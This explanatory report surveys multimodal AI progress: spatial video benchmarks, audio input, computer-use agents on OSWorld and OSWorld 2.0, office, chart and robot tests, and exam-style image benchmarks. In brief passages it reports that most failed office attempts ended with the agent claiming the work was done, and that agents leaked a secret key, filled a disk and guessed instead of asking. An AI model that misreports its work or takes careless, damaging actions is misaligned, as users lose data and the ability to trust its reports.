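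Reasoning tokens helped more when the models had subtitles. They raised the 122-billion-parameter version's score by 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without, but lowered the small KimiVL's score by 3.3 points in both cases. This fits the pattern for still images, where longer thinking helps mainly after the model has read the picture correctly.

### Cambrian-S and the limits of scale

*Cambrian-S*, a paper by LeCun and others at New York University and Stanford, argues that models need "spatial supersensing", the ability to build a model of the three-dimensional world from continuous video, keep it up to date and use it to predict what comes next.

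The researchers first tested whether models are bad at spatial questions simply because they have seen too few of them. They used VSI-Bench, where models watch short videos of indoor scenes and then estimate distances, count objects or plan a route. People score about 79%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.5%.

To create training data, Yang and colleagues started with scans of real rooms that recorded the size and position of each object. A program used these records to fill in question templates, such as one asking which of two objects is closer to a third. They also added simulated rooms and automatically labelled images, and the full dataset, VSI-590K, had 590,667 questions.

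Training on a mixture of this spatial data and general video questions raised a model's VSI-Bench score from 35.7% to 65.1%. The finished Cambrian-S model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 67.5%. Training on the spatial data alone gave 69.2% but lowered the Video-MME score from 62.6% to 54.1%. Scans of real rooms were the most useful source. One collection of 1,201 scans raised a weaker model's score from 28.5% to 56.3%, while images from online room tours with automatic labels raised it only to 32.5%.

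Some of the gain may come from learning typical answers, such as how long tables usually are. On a version of VSI-Bench that removes many such shortcuts, the score fell to 59.9%, still above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.1%. Route planning, which was absent from the spatial training data, was the weakest of the eight tasks at 41.8%.

The researchers then tested the model on VSI-SUPER, which has two tasks with much longer videos:

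- **Recall.** Someone has edited an odd object, such as a teddy bear, into four places in a room tour, and other tours pad the video to between 10 minutes and 4 hours. The model has to choose the order in which the object appeared in the four places.
- **Counting.** The model has to count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs, across a series of rooms.

Cambrian-S scored 38.3% on recall with 10-minute videos, 6.0% with one-hour videos and zero with longer ones. Its counting score was 0.6% with 10-minute videos and zero with longer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on recall and 10.9% on counting with one-hour videos, but two-hour videos exceeded its context window.

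The recall score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers, since guessing among the four options would give 25%. For counting, each answer's relative error is compared with ten tolerances, from 5% to 50%, and the score is the share of tolerances that the error is below. If there are 40 chairs, an answer of 30 is off by 25% and scores 50%, while an answer of 20 is off by 50% and scores zero. Gemini's counts levelled off at small numbers however many objects there were, so its scores on long videos were bound to be near zero.

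Yang and colleagues conclude that scaling data and models is essential but "alone it cannot unlock true spatial supersensing". They argue that something other than data or context window size must be missing, because more data solved most of the short-video problem, yet the same model failed even on 10-minute videos that fit in its window.

They suggest that the missing part is prediction, and they added a small network that predicts the vectors of the next frame and treats the prediction error as "surprise". For recall, the system compresses unsurprising frames and retrieves the stored frames most relevant to the question. For counting, it treats a spike in surprise as a sign of a new room, counts the objects in the room it has just left, clears its memory and adds up the counts at the end. Recall stayed at about 40% for one-hour videos. When the researchers asked for a running count during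 the video, the score was 38% at 10 minutes and about 28% at two hours.

### Whether the argument holds up

The evidence from VSI-SUPER soon looked weaker. Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, solved the recall task with SigLIP, an image-text matcher similar to CLIP. Their program picks the four frames that best match "teddy bear", checks which location each one resembles and puts them in order. It scored 98.3% on 10-minute videos and about 95% on 4-hour ones, with no language model and no understanding of space.

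Another test played each 10-minute counting video several times in a row. The number of different chairs stayed the same, but the surprise method's score fell from 42% to zero after five repeats. The method treats every room as new, so it counts the same chairs again each time.

Results from 2026 allow a better test of the argument. *Space-X* (2026) gives Gemini 3.8 Flash programs that select parts of a video and keep records of objects and events. The table compares the resulting scores on the eight VSI-Bench tasks with those from *Cambrian-S*.

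| Task (score, %) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cambrian-S | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash with Space-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 43.8 | 73.2 | 45.9 | 49.5 |
| Distance in metres | 34.9 | 50.5 | 30.4 | 40.0 |
| Object size | 64.3 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Room size | 42.8 | 72.2 | 50.6 | 55.3 |
| Which object is closer | 61.1 | 71.1 | 59.6 | 71.4 |
| Direction | 47.8 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
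| Route planning | 45.9 | 41.8 | 53.1 | 87.5 |
| Order of appearance | 71.3 | 80.1 | 59.2 | 87.3 |
| Average | 51.5 | 67.5 | 53.1 | 66.4 |

A much newer general model barely outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the comparison is a little unfair because Flash models are smaller than Pro ones. Spatial training helped most with counting and measurement, while external memory helped most with routes and order. The two approaches look complementary, and combining them might bring a model close to the human score.

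Newer long-video tests use continuous footage instead of spliced clips. *LongSpace* (2026) draws on 159 hours of room tours and includes tasks such as recalling a route. For *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026), Gu, Xin and colleagues collected 285 hours of video from streets, shops, stations and other places, and some recordings last over four hours. Models have to put places or objects in order, recall which way the camera was moving and count objects.

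The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4% overall, compared with 34.5% for GPT-5.4 and 34.2% for Cambrian-S. Using surprise, the proposed remedy, did not improve Cambrian-S on real footage; that version scored 32.9%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on one task counts against the pessimistic conclusion. It scored 63.8% at putting four places in order, while every other model scored about 25% or less, which is no better than guessing. Google hasn't explained the difference, but a general model has evidently learned part of what *Cambrian-S* argued would need a new approach.

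The test conditions also partly explain the low scores. Most models received 128 frames from each video, however long it was. For the longest recording, that is one frame every two minutes, so an object in view for ten seconds would usually not appear in any frame. Most models were less accurate on longer videos, which is consistent with their missing more of the content. Gu and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

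Counting remains difficult with every method. *HIMMEL* (2026) encodes the motion between full frames in compact tokens, but this raised the VSI-SUPER counting score only from 18.5 to 20.2. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) describes a model that updates itself as it processes a video. The model counted far better than its competitors on long VSI-SUPER videos. In Gu's tests, a small version counted almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored close to chance on the other three tasks.

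*Cambrian-S* was right that good performance on short clips doesn't carry over to long videos. Its claim that scale can't close the gap is stronger than its evidence supports, since its largest model had only 7 billion parameters and was trained mostly on short videos.

### How sound enters

A voice assistant can handle speech directly or through transcripts, as ChatGPT's 2023 voice feature did. With transcripts, the developer can use any text model and can read and filter everything that goes in and out. But a transcript loses tone, usually drops pauses and background noise, and often garbles overlapping speech.

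In the direct approach, software converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. An audio encoder turns short slices of the spectrogram into tokens, much as a vision encoder does with patches of an image. To speak, the model generates audio tokens, and a decoder turns them into a waveform. With this approach, tone, timing and overlapping voices can affect the reply.

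Giving a model audio directly uses many more tokens than giving it a transcript. At Gemini's earlier rate of 32 tokens per second, an hour of speech takes 115,200 tokens, roughly ten times as many as its transcript. Using audio directly also limits the choice of model, since GPT-6.2 Astra still accepts speech only as a transcript.

*Video-MME-v2* offers some evidence of how much models gain from audio input. It gave the original audio to models that accept sound and gave the others subtitles or a transcript.

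| Model | Added input | Overall score, frames only | Overall score, with added input | Gain on the easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Sound | 38.2 | 49.4 | 20.8 |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | Sound | 29.9 | 38.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 | Text | 26.4 | 37.0 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Text | 27.3 | 36.1 | 13.8 |

*Video-MME-v2* attributes clear gains to native audio, but models that received only text gained almost as much, so most of the benefit probably comes from the words. Gemini's larger gain on the easiest level may reflect more than the words, because that level includes questions such as whether the sound's tone matches the scene's mood. A fairer test would give the same model the audio in one run and a perfect transcript in another.

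### Live conversation

Processing audio directly made conversation much faster. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, replied in an average of 0.32 seconds, about as fast as people reply to each other. OpenAI's 2023 voice feature took 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

Reasoning tokens delay a model's response. A user who types a question may be willing to wait 20 seconds for a better answer, but a silence that long is too long for a spoken conversation. A live assistant can keep talking while a slower model works in the background, though the slower model's answer still arrives late.

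Live video is harder because the assistant has to keep processing new video while it talks. In late 2025, Yang and colleagues tested two products for live use, Gemini Live and GPT-Realtime, on keeping a running count of chairs across many rooms. Both scored under 15% on 10-minute videos and close to zero on two-hour ones, though this is an unusual task for a voice assistant.

Newer models do better on OVO-Bench, which contains questions about what has happened in a video up to a given moment. ByteDance Seed reports 80.7% for Seed2.1 Pro and 64.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These scores measure accuracy, not how quickly a model would reply in a live conversation.

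### Compared with still images

On short clips, models have improved about as fast as on still images, and TOMATO scores more than doubled in about two years. Models have improved more slowly at understanding space over time. On ERQA, which mainly uses still images, scores rose from 70.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon later the same year, but on VSI-Bench, the general Gemini models in the table gained less than two points. Models also do worse on video than on images in Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of everyday visual skills.

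Video needs far more tokens than still images, which explains part of the difference. A model can use thousands of tokens on one photo and then zoom in, but an hour of video at that level of detail would take millions. Companies have also had less reason to work on video, because much of the paid work involves documents and computer screens, which can be processed as still images.

The pace is hardest to judge for sound. Direct speech processing cut the reply delay by roughly 90% in a single step in 2024, a change as dramatic as any advance in images. But it mainly made assistants more pleasant to talk to, and the *Video-MME-v2* results suggest that models still get most of what they need from the words.

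## Using screens, documents and robots

A model has to be right only once to answer a question about a picture, but many times in a row to book a flight or clear a table, because each action changes the situation for the next one.

A model that acts this way is called an agent. A program sends it a screenshot or camera frame, and the model writes a command. The program carries out the command and sends a new image, and the cycle repeats until the model ends the task. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet missing its June total. The model clicks on the empty cell by writing its coordinates, (210, 237), then types "200" and presses Enter. A wrong click can delete a file or send an unfinished email.

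Small errors compound over a long task. If each step works with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a 50-step task succeeds 36% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% raises this to 61%. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes gets the same benefit, so checking the new image after each action matters as much as choosing the action well.

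### OSWorld

The standard test of computer use is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. It gives a model a computer running Ubuntu Linux and a task, such as filling the background layer of an open image with green. Epoch AI describes this task as median in length, at six clicks or keyboard entries. Only 12% of the tasks need more than 20. A program checks only the final state of the machine.

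Scores rose from about 12% in 2024 to 66.3% by 2025, and kept rising. In August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the best single model, Claude Fable 5, completed 86.0% of tasks, and the best agent system, which surrounds a model with extra software, completed 90.2%.

People completed 72.4% of the tasks, but this is a weak standard. The testers were college students, some of whom probably had to learn unfamiliar programs during the test. They also took the original version. XLANG Lab released a repaired version in July 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025) and has since changed about 10% of the instructions. People would probably do better on the repaired tasks, and part of the models' improvement may come from the repairs.

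Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One answer key contains the wrong number. In another task, the model must find rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th", but the checker rejects any search not set to noon on both days. Other checks are too lax. A model told to zoom out "a little bit" passes even if it shrinks the spreadsheet until it is unreadable. A score of 90% may therefore be close to the ceiling, though the lax checks make the exact ceiling hard to determine.

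OSWorld is also only a partial test of vision. About 15% of its tasks need only typed commands, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with a short Python program. Fable 5 scored its 86.0% without a special channel for running code, but Epoch AI saw some models without such a channel install Python packages anyway.

Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. If the same share applied to Fable 5's failures, its real score would be about 88%. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking were more common than misplaced clicks.

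*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to show where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The failures still included clicking errors and actions unrelated to the subgoal.

### Work that takes hours

OSWorld's tasks take people about two minutes, which is short for a job worth delegating. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and look up an employee's details in an old report. A new email may change the task halfway through, and the agent should ask the user if the evidence conflicts.

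In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. With partial credit, based on about 27 checkpoints per task, it scored 54.8%.

That is a steep fall from more than 80% on the original test, but no steeper than we'd expect from the length of the new tasks. The original tasks took about 30 steps, while the new ones took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318, or 10.6 times as many. If steps succeed or fail independently, a model that completes 80% of 30-step tasks should complete 0.8^10.6, or about 9%, of 318-step tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% when it took one action at a time. This is only a rough check, because the steps aren't independent and the new tasks differ in other ways, but it suggests that models aren't much worse at individual steps in the new tasks.

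Agents forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived while they worked, and guessed when they should have asked. Such errors outnumbered visual ones. In a purchasing task, the agents kept following a rule after a chat message had overridden it. They also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes, so they gained little from looking again.

Some failures did involve vision. On a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up advertisement, the model correctly located the close button in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the model clicked. A faster loop between screenshot and click would fix this, but better image encoders wouldn't. In another task, agents read the dimensions off an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

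Scores rose quickly after June. Steel's leaderboard for the test lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% of tasks completed, with a partial score of 77.9%. If the model passed or failed each of the 27 checkpoints independently, that partial score would mean completing only about 0.1% of tasks. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks.

These later figures need some caution, because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run. For Opus 5, the software company Vellum quotes Anthropic's figure of 39.6% of tasks completed, while Snorkel AI, which helped to create the benchmark, measured 31.4%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports partial-credit scores of 83.5% for Fable 5.1 and 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.2 lost about a third fewer points than Fable 5.1, but the share of tasks it completed must be lower than 89.3%.

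Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost was a bigger obstacle in June, when Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task. Since it completed one task in five, each completed task cost about $350.

An agent can also do harm while producing a correct result. In the June tests, one agent published a software project with a secret access key still in it. Another found that the computer had 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A user who has to watch for such mistakes saves less time than the completion rate suggests.

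### How far computer use trails software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compares progress on computer use with progress in other fields. METR is a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it.

METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task depends on the task's length as follows:

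P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is zero for most computer tasks. The slope β measures how strongly a task's length affects success. At METR's usual value of 0.6, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

When METR has results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, it can find the values of h and β that fit best. For many benchmarks, only an overall score is published, which isn't enough to determine both values, so METR sets β to 0.6 and looks for the h that reproduces the score.

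Suppose a test has equal numbers of 1-minute, 4-minute and 16-minute tasks. The formula predicts that a model with an 8-minute horizon will succeed on 86% of the 1-minute tasks, 65% of the 4-minute tasks and 35% of the 16-minute tasks, or 62% on average. If a model's published score is 62%, its estimated horizon is therefore 8 minutes.

This works reasonably well as long as the horizon lies within the range of task lengths. For a score of 90% on the same test, the estimate is about 76 minutes if β is 0.6 but only 29 minutes if β is 1.2. METR had only the overall score for OSWorld, so its estimate is rough. It took the task lengths from human demonstrations and divided them by the human success rate, so a two-minute task counts as 2.8 minutes.

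Across nine benchmarks, METR found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were around two minutes, 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was almost two years behind.

Inaccurate mouse clicks are one explanation for the lag. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. But METR found a similar lag on WebArena, where models could read a web page's text and structure instead of looking at it, so poor vision can't have been the only cause. Training probably contributed too, since a program can check millions of mathematics answers with little computing power, while every practice attempt at using a computer requires running a whole machine.

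METR's formula also gives a rough estimate of progress since then. If every task had the median length, Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on the original OSWorld would imply a horizon of about 18 minutes, and its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 would imply about 20 minutes. This close agreement is somewhat reassuring, because the first estimate extrapolates up from short tasks and the second extrapolates down from long ones. Fable 5.1's score of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 would imply about 65 minutes.

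Horizons for software tasks have grown as well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. It estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days measured from 2023, or every 89 days measured from 2024. If the trend continued, the software horizon would have reached 26 hours by September 2026 at the slower rate and 55 hours at the faster one.

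In autumn 2026, the time horizon for software tasks was probably around 25 to 50 times as long as the one for computer use, a gap somewhat smaller than in 2025 or about the same. The computer-use horizon grew from about two minutes to about an hour in 18 months, which is five doublings, but the software horizon kept growing too. METR was right that the two were improving at similar rates.

The 65-minute figure may be too high. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, so success rates rise less on shorter tasks than expected from the formula. Many of these tasks are hard for agents because of other features, such as moving pop-ups.

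### Office files, technical drawings and charts

The best models now do short office tasks with little difficulty. Artificial Analysis had models edit files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on the 52 tasks, with partial credit allowed.

Misreading the screen was the largest remaining problem. It caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models whose errors Artificial Analysis examined. Five leading models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the top models' losses came from two tasks that required following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks.

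The models rarely detected their errors. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with a report that the work was done, with no mention of a problem. Running a task again doesn't reliably correct errors, because some models made the same mistake on every attempt.

A model can do much of this work without looking at the screen. When given tools to run code on the files, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher than they did using the browser, at a third to a half of the cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. Looking at the screen remains useful for programs that a model can't operate any other way.

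Agents can't bypass technical drawings and scans so easily. On 10 November, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind test with 200 tasks from ten industries. Agents receive files such as architectural plans, circuit diagrams and clinical scans, and must produce a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or marked-up image. They can run code, search the web and open images.

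In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), experts wrote about 70 criteria per task and weighted each one. "Regression" criteria are basic checks that models should pass, and "Climb" criteria are harder ones meant to separate strong models. The main score is the share of the total Climb weight that a model earns. If the only Climb criteria had weights of 5, 3 and 2, a model that met the first two but missed the third would score 80%.

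Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within ten points of Fable 5.2 and cost $1.11 per task, compared with $31.97 for Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2's score of 57% reflects the grading criteria its work met, not the share of tasks it completed. A report can meet most of its criteria and still contain an error that makes it useless. The published results include no human baseline, so the score doesn't show how far the model is from an expert. Another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, graded the work. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the grades. Google created the test, but a competitor's model came first, which is reassuring.

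The test also mixes seeing with research, calculation and writing. Chartography, by the data company Surge AI, focuses more narrowly on chart reading. According to Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, it covers specialist charts such as survival curves from medical trials, contour maps and Bode plots, which show how a circuit responds to different frequencies. It still tests knowledge as well as sight, because reading these charts requires understanding what they mean.

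Scores on Chartography have risen fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 45.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% two months later. Anthropic reports a larger jump without tools, from 44.8% for Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Fable 5.2. Errors roughly halved in both cases. The comparison between the OpenAI models is somewhat uneven because Astra belongs to a more powerful line than Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored 53.6%.

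The improvement was much smaller in work with documents. Surge AI also runs GDP.pdf, a benchmark that uses documents and requests from professionals' actual work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2%, a gain of 3.5 points, compared with 26 points in reading charts.

### From camera images to movements

A robot uses the same loop as an agent at a computer, with movements in place of clicks. A vision-language-action model is a multimodal model trained to produce those movements. A simple example is Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, which receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and outputs eight numbers. Three specify how far to move the robot's hand in each direction, three specify how to rotate it, one sets the gripper, and one indicates whether the task is finished.

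RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 levels and represents each level as a token, so the language model can output a movement as it would output a word. If the robot's hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, each level is about 0.8 millimetres wide. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture and the model runs again.

The largest version of RT-2 could choose a new movement only one to three times per second, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass. Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, plans 50 successive movements at once, enough for one second at its fastest rate. It adds a smaller network to PaliGemma that starts from random numbers and refines them into these movements. Planning ahead makes the motion smoother, but the robot reacts later if it carries out much of the plan before using a new image.

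These models learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements, and the model is then trained to predict what the person did. Collecting such data is slow. The 130,000 demonstrations used to train RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, took 17 months to collect with 13 robots, whereas the web has billions of captioned pictures.

Pictures from the web make up for some of this shortage. RT-2, which learned from these pictures as well as from robot demonstrations, succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects and settings, compared with 32% for RT-1. This is one of the clearest cases of better visual recognition improving a robot's actions. RT-2 could recognize objects that no robot in its training had handled, but the pictures didn't teach it any kinds of movement that weren't in the demonstrations.

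Learning by imitation also makes errors compound faster. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off course, the next image may look unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another error more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. Developers therefore record people correcting the robot and collect data in many different places. Physical Intelligence found in 2025 that after training in about 100 settings, its π0.5 model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

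General models are improving quickly at controlling simulated robots. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the RoboDojo Sim test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation leaves out many of the problems of a real kitchen, such as a wet plate or a drawer that sticks.

Robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in simulation, but Stanford HAI reported 12% success on household tasks in real homes. Part of the difference may be compounding, since a household task combines many simple actions. If each action succeeded 89.4% of the time, a chain of ten would succeed 33% of the time. The rest of the gap would have to come from harder actions or from differences between simulations and homes.

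A household robot with a 12% success rate would fail at about seven of every eight jobs, so robots can't yet do general housework reliably. Robots are much more dependable in narrow jobs, such as moving shelves around a warehouse built for them. Driverless taxis also work outside the laboratory, but they rely on detailed maps and sensors that most multimodal models don't use.

Driving also shows how slowly reliability can improve. METR estimated in 2025 that the time between failures of Tesla's driving system was doubling about every 20 months, while the length of software tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every few months. Cars have to handle rare events, and examples of these take a long time to collect. Companies also can't let a car learn from crashes the way an agent can learn from failed programs.

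### Whether better sight has led to more finished work

Better visual perception has clearly helped models with short tasks on a screen. OSWorld attributed most of the failures it examined in 2024 to inaccurate clicks, and by December 2026 several models lost no points to inaccurate clicks in office programs. The connection is weaker for longer work. The table shows some of the scores that Anthropic published in November 2026. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects.

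| Model | Chartography (%) | OSWorld 2.1, partial (%) | Remote Labor Index (%) | RoboDojo Sim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8 | 83.5 | 17.9 | 27.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 | 79.5 | 20.8 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4 | 87.2 | 21.3 | 39.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4 | 89.3 | 41.3 | 64.9 |

Good chart reading is evidently not enough for a model to do well at operating a computer or completing freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra reads charts far better than Fable 5.1 but is worse at operating a computer and only slightly better at freelance projects. It reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but completes half as many projects. Fable 5.2 improved on everything at once, so its better vision may have contributed to its other gains, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

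On a computer, models doing long tasks are limited mainly by how well they keep track of instructions and check the result. In document work, the main limit seems to be professional judgement. On a Surge AI test of tax assignments, the best model met the required standard in 10.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 4.8%. Many of the difficulties lay in noticing issues that the client had missed. Robots have too few demonstrations to learn from, react slowly and often have no sense of touch. A camera can show a robot exactly where a wet glass is, but the robot also has to learn how hard to grip it.

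## Exam-style image tests and how much of the score is sight

Exam questions with pictures became a standard way to compare multimodal models after 2023, and by 2026 the best models scored higher than the students who had set the human baseline. But these exams also test knowledge and reasoning, and some of the questions can be answered without the picture, so the scores don't show that models see as well as educated people.

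*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), the best-known of these tests, has 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. They cover 30 subjects in art, business, science, medicine, the humanities and engineering, and include images such as charts, maps, chemical structures and sheet music. About 94% are multiple-choice, usually with four options. In a typical example from *MMMU Pro* (2026), a results page by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, the model has to pick the best explanation for a trend shown in an image: migration to Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions or famine.

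To provide a human baseline, 90 college seniors each answered 30 questions in their own subject. They could consult textbooks but not the internet. The worst result was 76.2%, the middle 82.6% and the best 88.6%. Each subject had three students, so the 88.6% probably combines the top scores from every subject. That is a high standard for students, but professionals might do better.

GPT-4 with vision scored 56.8% on MMMU in November 2023. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's list with 90.6% on a different test, the four-option format of MMMU-Pro, which is a harder 2024 revision of MMMU.

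| Model | Date | Test | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with vision | Nov 2023 | MMMU | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | MMMU | 69.1 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | MMMU-Pro | 64.0 | 36.0 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | MMMU-Pro | 77.4 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | MMMU-Pro | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | MMMU-Pro | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | MMMU-Pro | 90.6 | 9.4 |

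On MMMU-Pro alone, the error rate fell from 36.0% to 9.4% in 25 months, a factor of 3.8, so it halved about every 13 months. Since GPT-4 with vision, it has fallen by a factor of 4.6 in just under three years. This longer comparison starts with an MMMU score and ends with an MMMU-Pro score, so it slightly understates the progress, because GPT-4o scored about five points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU.

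Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated. The top three models are within 1.5 points of each other, and each score has a standard deviation of about one point. Some entries are also clearly unreliable. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, worse than guessing, while the lighter Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%, so the Plus run probably failed for technical reasons.

### How a score can rise without better sight

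Some questions can be answered from their text alone. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples that Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, answered correctly. One asks who most strongly supported the Grange, which is represented by a figure in a cartoon. The model identified the Grange as a farmers' organization and chose "Western farmers". The other asks for the labels on a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium, and only one option lists the stages in the order they happen.

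Models can answer many questions in image tests without seeing the images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, ran models on six image tests with the images removed. Google's Gemini Pro still scored 42.9% on MMMU, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. The version of Gemini Pro with vision scored 44.4% with the images, only 1.5 points more.

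Multiple choice also rewards partial knowledge, because a model can rule out bad options. When MMMU-Pro raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. Guessing explains only about half of that fall. If GPT-4o had known 53% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored 64.7% with four options and 59% with the expanded options. The other five points probably came from eliminating weak options, though the added wrong answers may also have been more tempting than the old ones.

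Questions can also leak into training data. MMMU's collectors tried to choose questions whose answers weren't printed next to them, but the test has been public since 2023. Chen and colleagues suspected that leaked questions had helped Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model that scored 43.6% on MMMU without images. Its underlying language model scored 25.7%, and adding the images raised Sphinx's score by only 1.2 points. Memorized questions would explain this, but the same language model scored 35.1% after seeing two worked examples. About half of the gap between the two models may therefore come from learning how to answer this kind of question.

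A model can exploit patterns in how people write questions without having seen the test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it had not been trained on, the model beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Finally, better knowledge and reasoning raise the score even on questions that need the picture. Experts examined 150 of GPT-4's errors on MMMU and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Fixing every perception error would have raised the model's score by about 15 points, to 72%, so the rise to around 90% must have involved more than better perception. On ten-option MMMU-Pro, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write out its reasoning raised its score from 42.7% to 55.0%, with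 the same images and vision encoder.

### What MMMU-Pro fixed

MMMU-Pro's creators tried to remove the shortcuts in three steps:

1. Four text-only models answered each question ten times without the image. The researchers dropped a question if at least three of the models got it right more than half the time, and sampled 1,800 of the questions that remained.
2. Experts added wrong answers with the help of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730.
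3. Annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a photo or screenshot, so that the model receives the question and the picture as a single image.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU. Its score fell to 64.7% after the text filter, 54.0% with the extra options and 49.7% on the screenshots. The screenshots mainly test whether a model can read the question from an image, and once it has, it can use the same text shortcuts as before. GPT-4o lost only 4.3 points on the screenshots, while the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 14.

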